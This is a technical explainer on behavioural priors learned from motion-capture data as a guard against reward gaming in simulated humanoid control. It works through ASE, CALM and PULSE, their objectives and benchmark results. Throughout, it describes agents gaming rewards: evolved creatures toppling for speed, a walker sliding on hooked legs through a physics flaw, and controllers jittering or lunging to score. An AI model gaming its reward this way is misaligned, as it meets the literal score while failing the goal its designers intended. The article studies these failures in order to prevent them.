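# Behavioural priors learned from reward-free data as a guard against reward gaming

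## Reward gaming and the idea of a behavioural prior

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller, or agent, by trial and error until it earns a high numerical score, called the reward. A person writes the reward to stand for something they want, such as making a simulated human figure run. Sometimes the score goes up but the person still does not get what they wanted, which researchers call reward gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended.

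A behavioural prior is one possible guard against reward gaming. It is a learned preference for behaviour that resembles a dataset, or a strict restriction to it, and it applies whatever reward the agent receives. The dataset is usually motion capture, which consists of recordings of how people's bodies move. This data is reward-free, meaning that it has no scores attached, and it often lacks any record of the forces or motor commands behind the movement. The hope is that an agent that can only move roughly as people do will still do roughly what a person would have done, even when its reward is badly written.

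### Policies, returns and rewards that arrive late

At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a simulated body, the positions and velocities of its parts) and takes an action $a$ (commands to its joints). A policy is the rule connecting the two. Its formula is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The return of a policy is the reward it collects over time, averaged over chance, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as a discounted sum, which written out is

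$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over runs of the policy. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and a reward $t$ steps away carries the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, say, a reward 34 steps away counts about half as much as one now. For a body that receives 30 commands a second, that is a little over a second. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the total, so that a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1.

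The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. For every pair of state and action it gives the discounted share of steps on which the policy is in that state and takes that action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\right]$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The return is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the occupancy of its state-action pair. Two policies with very different occupancy measures can therefore earn the same return, which causes most of the problems with reward gaming. The occupancy measure also makes "resembles the dataset" precise: the policy visits states about as often as they appear in the recordings. Where the recordings lack actions, the comparison covers states only.

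Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, study agents that train on reward-free experience and are given a reward only afterwards, the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning. Once the agent has the reward, it must produce a good policy immediately, through elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. The reward can be given as a function of the state (for example, 1 at a target and 0 everywhere else) or as a fairly small list of states with their rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the agent has no access to these rewards during training, though some methods train on random rewards that carry no information about the real tasks. The resulting policy is typically one member of a large family, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, selected by a latent vector $z$ that is computed from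 the reward at test time.

The order matters for gaming. An engineer who trains an agent for one reward can watch the result, spot a trick and patch the reward before anyone relies on the agent. When the reward arrives after training, any guard has to be in place before anyone knows what the reward will be. (There is some compensation. A user who notices a trick can rewrite the reward and try again without a new training run.)

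### Vague rewards and wrong rewards

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) translates "move with high speed" into a reward of 1 when $v_x^2 + v_y^2 > 2$ and 0 otherwise, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal velocities of the pelvis. The threshold is about 1.4 metres per second. If the goal is for the humanoid to run, this reward is underspecified, meaning that many behaviours satisfy it and only some of them are wanted. A brisk walk, a sideways gallop or a fast enough dive along the floor earns the same reward as running. Because the formula doesn't favour any of these behaviours over the others, a learning algorithm keeps whichever it happens to find.

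A reward is misspecified when the highest-scoring behaviour is not the intended one, so that better optimisation leads away from the goal. The running reward might become misspecified if it increased with speed without limit and some kind of tumbling turned out to be faster than running.

Something similar happened to Karl Sims in 1994, when he used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve the bodies and neural networks of simulated creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Sims co-authored, describes the result. Land creatures were scored on their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, turning their height into speed, and some added a somersault to carry the motion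 further. The fix was to let each body settle before measuring its movement.

Lehman and colleagues say that falling was simpler to evolve than active locomotion, but the anecdote does not establish that it earned the best score available. It can still count as gaming, because a search that stops at the first good score can exploit a reward whose true optimum would have been fine. Peter Krcah's later attempt to breed jumpers, in the same collection, is a cleaner case of misspecification. Krcah first scored the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were static towers. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times better than the earlier creatures without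 jumping.

Sims and Krcah evolved bodies as well as controllers, whereas a humanoid with a fixed skeleton cannot grow into a tower. A controller can still game its reward when the body is fixed, though. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics.

### Unnatural behaviour and gamed behaviour

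These movements all look absurd, but not all of them are cases of gaming, as the table shows. Apart from Sims's creatures, the examples come from Tirinzoni and colleagues, who compared three kinds of humanoid agent. Meta Motivo is their own model, with a motion-capture prior. ASE is an earlier method with a prior of a different design. TD3 is a standard learning algorithm, which they trained from scratch on one task at a time without motion data.

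| | Intended goal met | Intended goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Meta Motivo runs forward when the reward mentions only speed | ASE walks naturally but holds its arms high when the task is to hold them at middle height |
| **Not human-like** | TD3 jumps or moves forward as intended, in a way that most raters find less natural | Sims's creatures topple over instead of walking |

Gaming falls in the right-hand column, but some behaviour in that column isn't gaming, because gaming also requires a high score. On the walking task with arms at middle height, ASE earned a return of about 60, compared with 178 for TD3. ASE did badly on both the supplied reward and the goal, so this was an ordinary failure. Gaming can also occur outside the bottom row. If a humanoid's owner wants it to run to the door but gives it the running reward, it can earn full reward by running naturally towards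 the opposite wall, and making its movement more human-like would not prevent this.

Many studies of motion priors measure only what separates the rows of this table. They ask viewers to pick the more natural of two clips, or they compute the motion's distance from the recordings. A good result on either measure doesn't show which column the behaviour belongs in. Tirinzoni and colleagues, however, had raters judge success and human-likeness separately, and the raters sometimes found the Meta Motivo agent human-like in tasks they thought it had failed.

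### What recordings of people can and cannot supply

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give a general argument that recordings of people can help with a goal those people never heard of. Someone writing a reward describes what to do and easily forgets the much larger set of things not to do. People already avoid most of those things, so traces of their behaviour hold information about what to avoid. In one of the paper's toy environments, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. She has been walking about the room and the vase is still whole. The robot's algorithm looks for the reward that would best explain why Alice left the room in this state, infers a penalty for broken vases, and steers the robot around the vase. A motion prior draws on the same kind of evidence, but it learns resemblance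 to the recorded behaviour directly instead of inferring a reward. Shah and colleagues also assumed known dynamics and hand-coded features.

Many of the unstated wishes about bodily movement are physical. The review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* reports that people tend to walk at speeds close to the one that uses the least energy per metre, although studies disagree on whether to include the energy a body burns at rest. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) reports that people also accept using more energy overall to avoid overburdening their muscles. A simulated humanoid has no metabolism and feels no joint pain, so a reward for speed doesn't account for energy use or physical strain. The recordings reflect both, because both affected how the people in them moved.

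Recordings cannot supply the goal. The training set of Tirinzoni and colleagues holds 8,902 motions, about 29 hours, including running, dancing, household activities and people standing almost still. A prior learned from this data can favour any of these over flailing on the floor, but it contains no information about which of them the user wants now, so that has to come from the reward. If the reward favours the wrong recorded behaviour, the prior does not correct the error.

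A similar gap exists for harms that the recorded people never came near. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from any sensible route for Alice, their algorithm inferred almost no penalty for breaking it, and the robot went straight through it. Motion capture can have this gap on a larger scale. Tirinzoni and colleagues removed motions that involved objects, so their data has no vases and no examples of anyone avoiding one.

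Treating every departure from the data as harmful can penalise useful behaviour. Two simpler methods in the same experiments, which penalised changes to the room or the loss of reachable states, spared the distant vase. But they failed at a task where the robot had to put a fresh battery into a toy train without being told to, because using up the battery counted as damage. A prior that measures only distance from recordings is open to the same mistake, since an ugly but useful crawl under a barrier may lie as far from the data as a slide on hooked legs. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot arm with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal. The arm was rewarded for the height of a brick's underside and flipped the brick over, when the designer wanted it stacked. They place the two surprises on a spectrum and see no objective way to tell welcome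 ones from unwelcome ones.

### Where a prior can act

A designer can apply a behavioural prior as a penalty during training, as a restricted set of latents, or as a limit on search at test time.

*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses a prior as a training penalty for a humanoid controller. The total reward is $R_t + \lambda R_{\text{AMP}}$. The hand-written term $R_t$ rewards tracking the commanded speed, smoothness and posture, and penalises energy use and falls. The term $R_{\text{AMP}}$ comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded movement from the policy's own, and is higher when the policy's movement resembles the recordings. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this resemblance counts relative to $R_t$, so the policy will still move unnaturally if doing so raises $R_t$ by more than it lowers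 $\lambda R_{\text{AMP}}$. Meta Motivo applies a comparable penalty to a whole family of policies before any user's reward exists. A later reward can select among those policies but cannot change the trade-off made in training them.

Restricting the latents acts more like a hard constraint. A low-level policy learns from the data to turn each latent into joint commands, and a high-level policy, which pursues the supplied reward, can only choose latents. If every latent produces something close to recorded movement, the high-level policy cannot produce sliding on hooked legs, however well it would score. This condition is hard to meet because training has to make the entire latent space produce acceptable behaviour. A high-level policy that switches latents many times a second might still combine natural fragments into unnatural movement.

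The last place is the search that happens once the reward is known. A quickly computed latent is often not the best one available, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of work that adapts a pretrained behavioural foundation model further at test time. (A behavioural foundation model is a single policy that a user can prompt with a reward, a goal pose or a motion, without retraining.) More search can increase the return on the supplied reward, but it also creates more opportunities to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. Krakovna and colleagues point out more generally that a strong algorithm may turn even a slight misspecification into an intricate unwanted solution that a weaker one would never have found. Limiting how far the search may stray from its starting point therefore also guards against reward gaming.

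All three can make the agent worse at some behaviours. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers five gaits from walking to jumping, reports that motion priors help with periodic, stability-oriented movement and recommends weakening or removing them for highly dynamic movement.

Evaluating any such system therefore requires knowing whether anyone measured gaming and how often the prior made the system miss the intended goal. Measuring gaming requires both the score on the supplied reward and a separate check on the goal, from human raters or from a second reward that wasn't used to choose the policy. For missed goals, researchers often report a normalised return, which is the method's return divided by that of a reference agent, usually one trained for that task alone. Without a separate check on the goal, a normalised return of 0.6 is hard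 to interpret, because the prior could have lowered it by blocking either the wanted behaviour or an exploit.

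## Adversarial skill embeddings in character animation: ASE and CALM

An animator may want a simulated gladiator to cross an arena and knock over a target. It is easy to write a reward for knocking over the target, but hard to write one that captures every detail of how a person would run, slow down and swing a sword. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed learning those details once from motion capture and reusing them for every later task.

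ASE (adversarial skill embeddings) first trains a low-level policy once, without a task, and then trains a separate high-level policy to choose latents for each task. The high-level policy has to learn every new task by trial and error, so ASE is better seen as a forerunner of the systems that compute a latent directly from a reward, although *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the behavioural foundation models.

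ASE took its discriminator from *AMP* (2021), which trained a separate policy for each task on a mix of the task reward and a reward for resembling motion clips. AMP's experiments showed that a prior learned from too narrow a set of clips can hurt task performance. In one task, the character had to move in a given direction at a changing target speed. With varied locomotion clips, it achieved a return of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The return fell to 0.46 with walking clips alone, because the character never ran, and to 0.63 with running clips alone, because it could not match the slower speeds.

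The reward for resembling the motion data is itself a proxy, and a policy can converge on a poor way of earning it. When AMP's character had to imitate a front flip, it sometimes just shuffled forwards to avoid falling. When the discriminator received no velocities, the character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling.

### Learning the skills

ASE's dataset has 187 clips, about 30 minutes in all. Some show everyday walking and running, and others show a gladiator with a sword and shield. Each clip is a bare sequence of states, with no marks to show where one skill ends and another begins. The simulated character has 37 degrees of freedom and carries a sword and shield of its own. The low-level policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ trains on the objective

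$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\text{JS}}\left(d^{\pi}(s,s')\,\|\,d^{\mathcal{M}}(s,s')\right) + \beta\, I(s,s';z \mid \pi)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are consecutive states, $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of transitions $(s, s')$ when the policy runs on random latents, and $d^{\mathcal{M}}$ is their distribution in the dataset $\mathcal{M}$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The mutual information $I$ measures how much a transition reveals about the latent $z$ that produced it. Peng and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.5.

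Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so ASE trains two further networks to approximate them. The discriminator $D(s,s')$ outputs a probability that a transition came from the recordings. It learns by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[\log D(s,s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,s')\right)\right]$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over transitions from the distribution in its subscript. (An extra penalty on the discriminator's gradients keeps the training stable.) The other network is an encoder, $q(z \mid s,s')$, which estimates the latent from the transition. At step $t$ the low-level policy then receives the reward

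$$r_t = -\log\left(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\right) + \beta \log q(z_t \mid s_t,s_{t+1})$$

With the discriminator term alone, the policy could repeat one easy, lifelike movement whatever its latent, a failure called mode collapse. The encoder term counteracts this. The mutual information equals $\mathcal{H}(z) - \mathcal{H}(z \mid s,s')$, the uncertainty about the latent before seeing the transition minus the uncertainty after. The designers fix the distribution of latents, so only $\mathcal{H}(z \mid s,s')$ can change, and the policy reduces it by making each latent produce recognisable movement. The average of $\log q$, plus the constant $\mathcal{H}(z)$, is a lower bound on the mutual information, so raising it pushes the mutual information up.

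Peng and colleagues also subtract a diversity penalty from the objective:

$$w_{\text{div}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s,z_1),\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,z_2)\right)}{D_z(z_1,z_2)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over states and pairs of random latents $z_1$ and $z_2$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions under the two latents, and $D_z = 0.5(1 - z_1^{\top} z_2)$ is the distance between the latents. The weight $w_{\text{div}}$ is 0.01. The penalty makes the policy's actions differ more as the latents get farther apart.

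The latents have 64 dimensions and lie on a sphere of radius 1. This prevents a high-level policy from choosing values far from anything the low-level policy trained on, which it could do if the latents came from a Gaussian distribution. During training, the latent changes partway through an episode so that the policy learns to move from one skill to another. One episode in ten begins with the character already fallen. Pretraining used more than 10 billion steps, or roughly ten years of simulated time.

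The discriminator never receives the latent, so it checks only whether a short stretch of movement resembles something in the dataset. This is also true when the high-level policy takes over.

### How natural skills can add up to bad behaviour

For a task with goal $g$, such as a target position, the high-level policy $\omega(z \mid s,g)$ picks a latent six times a second. The low-level policy runs at 30 steps a second, so it uses each latent for five steps. Even if every latent produces natural-looking movement when held for a few seconds, the high-level policy can still combine them badly.

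ASE's Reach task, in which the character has to bring the tip of its sword to a target point, shows how this can happen. The reward is $\exp(-5\|x^* - x^{\text{sword}}\|^2)$, where $x^*$ is the target and $x^{\text{sword}}$ the position of the tip, both in metres. A policy might alternate between starting an upward swing and starting a downward one, so that the tip trembles around the target. With an error of five centimetres, it would still earn 99% of the maximum reward. This example is hypothetical, but Peng and colleagues report that when the chosen latents change drastically from one moment to the next, the character keeps switching skills and its movement becomes jittery.

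Pretraining gives limited protection against the trembling that rapid switching between latents can cause. It holds each latent for between 1 and 150 steps, and if those lengths are evenly spread, only about one in thirty is five steps or shorter. A high-level policy that switches at every opportunity therefore produces sequences of latents that the low-level policy was rarely trained on. This counts as reward gaming if an animator wants the character to look alive, since a trembling gladiator can score well without doing so, but not if only the movement of the sword tip matters.

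The high-level policy can also choose latents that the data barely supports. *AMP* compares its method with a model in which a low-level policy first learned to track motion clips and a high-level policy then chose its latents. It warns that the distribution of these latents may differ from that in pretraining, and that the movement can then depart from the recordings. Bae, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation*, found the same weakness in continuous latent spaces, especially when the reward ignores movement quality, as in a navigation task that rewards only the final position.

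A spherical latent space doesn't by itself ensure that random latents will keep a character upright. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with spherical latents to copy recorded combat moves, then ran it on random points of the sphere. Only 0.1% of 1,000 runs lasted ten seconds without a fall. When they added training losses that covered the rest of the sphere, 99.8% did. ASE trains on random latents from the start, and in their comparison its character stayed upright but ended up repeating small arm swings.

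Support also depends on the character's state. ASE's dataset has no clips of getting up from the floor, so the low-level policy learned to get up without examples. In 500 trials, Peng and colleagues pushed the character with 500 to 1,000 newtons for half a second. It recovered from every fall, in 0.31 seconds on average, but sometimes with overly energetic spins and flips. The assumption that every latent produces natural motion therefore fails in at least some states.

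### The style reward in high-level training

ASE's main safeguard against jitter, besides the slow rate of switching, is to keep the discriminator in use. The high-level policy trains on

$$r_t = w_G\, r^G(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g) - w_S \log\left(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\right)$$

where $r^G$ is the task reward, $w_G = 0.9$ and $w_S = 0.1$. The discriminator stays frozen, so this stage needs no motion data.

With these weights, the style term has only a mild influence. When $D = 0.5$, meaning the discriminator cannot distinguish the movement from a recording, the term adds $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07, to the reward at each step. A gain of 0.08 in the task reward would offset losing all of it. Most of the restriction therefore has to come from the low-level policy.

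Earlier work had found that policies trained against a frozen discriminator often learn to exploit its quirks. Peng and colleagues report that their low-level policy largely prevents this by limiting the character's movements. They also found that the character tended to jitter and make unnecessary movements when they trained the high-level policy without the style term, and that adding the term made its movement smoother. They show this comparison only on video, without measuring how often the character jittered or how much the style term reduced return.

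### What ASE gained and lost against training from scratch

Peng and colleagues tested ASE on five tasks and compared it with policies that learned each task from scratch, without motion data. Returns in the table are normalised so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest. The ratio column, calculated from their figures, shows ASE's return divided by the return from training from scratch.

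| Task | Intended goal | From scratch | ASE | Ratio | ASE without the encoder term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Bring the sword tip to a point within a metre | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| Speed | Travel in a given direction at 0 to 7 m/s | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Steering | Travel one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Location | Move to a given place | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
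| Strike | Knock over a target with the sword | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

ASE clearly beat training from scratch on Reach, with an average error of about nine centimetres. Random joint commands mostly make an untrained character fall over, whereas random latents make it try whole movements, which is a much better way to begin learning a task. Training from scratch scored higher on the other four tasks, which Peng and colleagues attribute to unnatural behaviour. In Location and Strike, for example, the character threw itself towards the target with wild, energetic movements.

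The Location result is the hardest to interpret. Its reward is $\exp(-0.5\,d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres. This is 0.61 at one metre and only 0.01 at three, so the return depends almost entirely on how soon the character arrives and whether it stays. ASE's return was a third lower than that of the policies trained from scratch. Perhaps it lost only the speed gained by flinging a body across the floor, which animators would not want. But a character that ran past the target or stopped short would also score lower, and Peng and colleagues did not count arrivals. It is also unclear whether the policies trained from scratch were gaming the reward in the strict sense, since they did reach the target and the reward did not depend on how they got there.

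The ablations show that a lifelike prior can still be a poor one. When Peng and colleagues removed both the encoder term and the diversity penalty, a large share of the character's random behaviour matched a single clip of someone standing idle. Standing idle resembles the data but doesn't help the character strike a target, and the return on Strike fell to 0.21. Removing only the diversity penalty hardly changed the returns, although the character then moved between fewer pairs of skills.

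Strike also depended on a hand-written rule. The reward measures how far the target has tipped over, and the episode ends if any part of the character other than the sword touches the target. Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) explain in *CALM*, a successor to ASE, that the rule keeps the character from crashing into the target. Running forwards is natural movement and common in the clips, so neither the latents nor the discriminator would discourage the character from knocking the target over by running into it, and the designers had to foresee that shortcut and rule it out themselves.

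### CALM: asking for a particular motion

CALM stands for conditional adversarial latent models. In ASE a latent satisfies the discriminator if it produces something that belongs in the dataset, whatever that is. A user who wants a crouching walk has no reliable way to find the latent for it. Tessler and colleagues tie each latent to a clip. An encoder network, $E$, turns a two-second motion $M$ into a latent $z = E(M)$, and the discriminator receives that latent along with the transition. The objective becomes

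$$\max_{\pi}\; -\mathbb{E}_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\left[D_{\text{JS}}\left(d^{\pi}(s,s' \mid z = E(M))\,\|\,d^{M}(s,s')\right)\right]$$

where $d^{M}$ is the distribution of transitions in that one motion and the average runs over motions in the dataset. ASE compares the mixture of everything the policy does with the mixture of everything in the recordings. CALM compares them motion by motion, which is stricter: a policy that matches every motion also matches the mixture, but not the other way round. If the requested clip is a walk, a lifelike crouch now counts as a fake. The policy can no longer ignore its latent, so CALM has no need of ASE's mutual-information term.

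To strengthen the link, Tessler and colleagues also train the discriminator to reject real transitions paired with the wrong latent. Two further losses draw the latents of overlapping clips together and spread the rest over the sphere.

CALM was trained on 160 clips, again about half an hour of material. Raters saw 40 reference motions with three attempts at each, and judged 78% of CALM's attempts similar to the reference, against 35% for ASE. CALM's movements under random latents were also slightly more diverse, scoring 19.8 against 18.6. Without the mismatched pairs, CALM's accuracy dropped to 62%.

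This gives the user a new way to restrict a high-level policy. To make the character travel in a chosen direction in a chosen style, Tessler and colleagues use the reward

$$r_t = \exp\left(-0.25\left\|\mathbf{d}^* - \frac{\mathbf{v}_t}{\|\mathbf{v}_t\|}\right\|^2\right) + \exp\left(-4\|z_t - \hat{z}\|^2\right)$$

where $\mathbf{d}^*$ is the requested direction (a vector of length 1), $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the character's velocity, $z_t$ is the latent the high-level policy chooses and $\hat{z}$ is the latent of the requested motion. A character moving in exactly the wrong direction still earns 0.37 from the first term, so perfect steering can add at most 0.63. A latent only 29 degrees away from $\hat{z}$ on the sphere already loses that much from the second term. Holding a latent further away than this never raises the total, however well it steers. ASE's style term is far weaker, and it only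 requires the movement to resemble something in the dataset.

The character learned to run, walk with a raised shield and walk in a crouch. Raters recognised the requested style every time for running and 81% of the time for walking, and the direction of travel closely matched the request in both cases. These results required delicate tuning of the reward.

The user can then write a short list of rules, such as "run to the target, kick it when close, then stand still", instead of a reward for the whole task. Tessler and colleagues tried 18 combinations of gait, task and final movement, and all scored between 0.96 and 1 without further training. None of these episodes needed a reward for knocking the target over, so there was no such reward to game.

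CALM supplements an underspecified reward by having the user choose a recorded clip that shows how the character should move, so the movement no longer depends on the recordings alone. This works only if the dataset contains a suitable clip. Tessler and colleagues offer no guarantee for motions outside the dataset, and they saw a tiptoe walk come out as a bouncing one. Even for recorded motions, more than a fifth of the attempts failed to convince the raters, and requests to stand idle could produce tiny, unrealistic movements that made the character drift slowly.

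CALM also allows rapid switching between latents when the user leaves out the term that keeps them near a clip. Tessler and colleagues also trained high-level policies on task rewards alone, and the character learned to aim its shield at a projectile and to hold its sword tip at a chosen point. They attribute these abilities to the repeated choice of new latents and consider them a strength, because the policy can produce movements that nobody recorded. A policy can also exploit the reward by switching latents in this way, so limiting the switching would prevent some useful movements too.

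### What later work kept and dropped

Some projects reused these systems with few changes. *PhysicsFC* (2025) uses CALM, with the same 64-dimensional latents, as the base layer of a simulated footballer. Yuan and colleagues describe CASE, which extends CALM with training techniques for more agile and varied movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues rebuilt ASE and CALM with a different learning algorithm to serve as baselines for Meta Motivo.

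The spherical latent space has outlasted the rest of the design. BFM-Zero, a controller for a physical humanoid robot, takes latents from a sphere in 256 dimensions, according to *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026). Adversarial training of the low-level policy has become less common, and many newer priors instead distil a controller that has learned to track recorded motions. Tan and colleagues give mode collapse as a reason for the change.

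*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a frozen model to reward style, but replaces ASE's discriminator with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded motion. According to *ExpertGen* (2026), the method adds noise to the policy's behaviour and measures how well the frozen model predicts that noise. A small error means the behaviour resembles the data and earns a high reward, which is added to the task reward. Like ASE's discriminator, the diffusion model can serve many tasks without the original recordings.

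Other researchers tried to solve the switching problem directly. *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023) replaced continuous latents with a finite set of codes. Bae and colleagues say this keeps the high-level policy close to the learned movements, but the jumps between codes also cause jitter. They therefore let the high-level policy choose only a discrete correction, which the system adds to a smoothly changing latent from a separate network. *NaP-Control* (2026) builds on a diffusion policy because it provides a prior that is smooth over time.

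Tan and colleagues set two simulated fighters against each other and found that better latents do not make up for a bad reward. Both fighters used the improved spherical prior throughout, and only the reward changed. A detailed reward for facing the opponent, staying close, moving fast and making contact often produced fighters that stood near each other without landing a coherent blow. Adding a discriminator reward for realistic motion made them punch repetitively. The fighters showed varied strikes, footwork and counters only when the researchers reduced the reward to hits and knockdowns. The comparison is qualitative, but it shows that fighters can use natural movements without fighting as intended.

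## Controllers distilled from motion tracking: PULSE and Task Tokens

ASE's discriminator rewards any movement that could have come from the dataset, whereas a motion tracker must follow one particular recording. At every step, it receives the recording's next pose and has to move the simulated body into it. A tracker trained on thousands of recordings learns to perform nearly all of them, including rare movements that an adversarially trained policy can fail to learn. But it needs a complete pose 30 times a second, which a reward alone does not provide. Designers therefore compress the tracker into a controller with a much smaller input, then train a task policy to provide that input.

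Distilling a controller from motion tracking predates both PULSE and Task Tokens. Yuan and colleagues describe TeamPlay, which trained simulated footballers to imitate football recordings, distilled the result into a low-level controller, and then used rewards to train drills such as dribbling and shooting.

### How PULSE compresses a tracker

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control*, built PULSE from about 40 hours of motion in AMASS, a large collection of motion capture. Their tracker, PHC+, trains on the reward

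$$r_t = 0.5\,r^{\text{track}}_t + 0.5\,r^{\text{amp}}_t + r^{\text{energy}}_t$$

The tracking term falls as the positions, rotations and velocities of the body parts deviate from the recording. The second term comes from a discriminator, and the third penalises effort at the joints, which prevents high-frequency jitter. This reward leaves little room for gaming because it specifies the motion of almost the whole body at every moment.

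A controller can still learn bad habits from the data. In some AMASS recordings the body sinks into the floor, and a simulated humanoid that starts from such a frame flies off the ground. Luo and colleagues removed these recordings and others with sudden jumps, leaving 11,313 motions for training and 138 for testing. PHC+ followed every training motion and 99.2% of the test motions. A motion counts as followed if the average distance between the humanoid's joints and the recorded ones never exceeds half a metre.

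Three networks then learn the tracker's skills. The encoder $\mathcal{E}(z \mid s, g)$ receives the body's state $s$ and the target $g$, which describes the next recorded pose, and produces a distribution over latents. The decoder $\mathcal{D}(a \mid s, z)$ turns the state and a latent into joint commands. The prior $\mathcal{R}(z \mid s)$ receives only the state and predicts which latents the encoder is likely to produce in that state. For instance, if the body is halfway through a stride, the prior should favour latents that complete it. Each latent has 32 dimensions, about half the number of the body's degrees of freedom.

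The networks learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a^{\text{PHC+}}_t - a_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mu^e_t - \mu^e_{t-1}\|^2 + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mathcal{E}(z \mid s_t, g_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{R}(z \mid s_t)\right)$$

The first term makes the decoder's commands $a_t$ match those of the tracker. The second, in which $\mu^e_t$ is the mean of the encoder's distribution at step $t$, discourages large jumps between consecutive latents. The third pulls the encoder and the prior together. Both are Gaussian, so for each dimension of the latent the divergence is

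$$\log\frac{\sigma^p}{\sigma^e} + \frac{(\sigma^e)^2 + (\mu^e - \mu^p)^2}{2(\sigma^p)^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu^p$ and $\sigma^p$ are the prior's mean and standard deviation and $\sigma^e$ is the encoder's standard deviation. The cost of departing from the prior's mean therefore depends on how many of the prior's own standard deviations the departure covers.

During this training, the new controller moves the body while PHC+ supplies the command it would have given in each state. This procedure, called DAgger, teaches the controller to recover from its own mistakes, since it practises in the states those mistakes lead to. The same networks trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher tracked only 32.6% of test motions. The distilled version tracked 97.1%, with an average position error of 54 millimetres, compared with 36 for PHC+.

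Accurate tracking doesn't guarantee a usable prior. Luo and colleagues also distilled PHC+ into a spherical latent space and into a set of discrete codes. Both versions tracked the recordings at least as successfully as PULSE, but random latents from either produced incoherent movement. Random latents from PULSE's prior produced long, stable and varied motion, and even got the humanoid up after a fall. Tan and colleagues argue that this family of methods can make sampling less reliable because it trains by reconstructing motion through a bottleneck.

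### Acting relative to the prior

For a new task, Luo and colleagues freeze the decoder and the prior and train a task policy by reinforcement learning. The joint commands are

$$a_t = \mathcal{D}\left(s_t,\; \mu^p(s_t) + z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \pi_{\text{task}}(z \mid s_t, g_t)$$

where $g_t$ now describes the task, such as a target's position. An output of zero gives the prior's most typical continuation of the present movement. An untrained policy, whose outputs scatter around zero, thus begins by trying out variations on human movement.

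This formula doesn't limit the size of $z_t$, so the policy can learn a large offset if that earns more reward. The decoder will produce some joint command even for latents that never occurred in distillation. Luo and colleagues suggest that their policies move naturally because human-like skills are easier to sample than unnatural ones. This bias in the search makes natural solutions likely to turn up first, but a longer search or a reward that strongly favours some odd movement could overcome it.

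Their ablations show how much the policy depends on the prior for competence. The task was to reconstruct whole-body motion from a virtual-reality headset and two hand controllers, with these results on unseen recordings:

| Version | Success | Body position error (mm) | Acceleration error (mm/frame²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PULSE | 93.4% | 88.6 | 9.1 |
| No learned prior | 45.6% | 115.0 | 7.5 |
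| Learned prior, but the policy's output is not relative to it | 18.1% | 108.6 | 11.2 |
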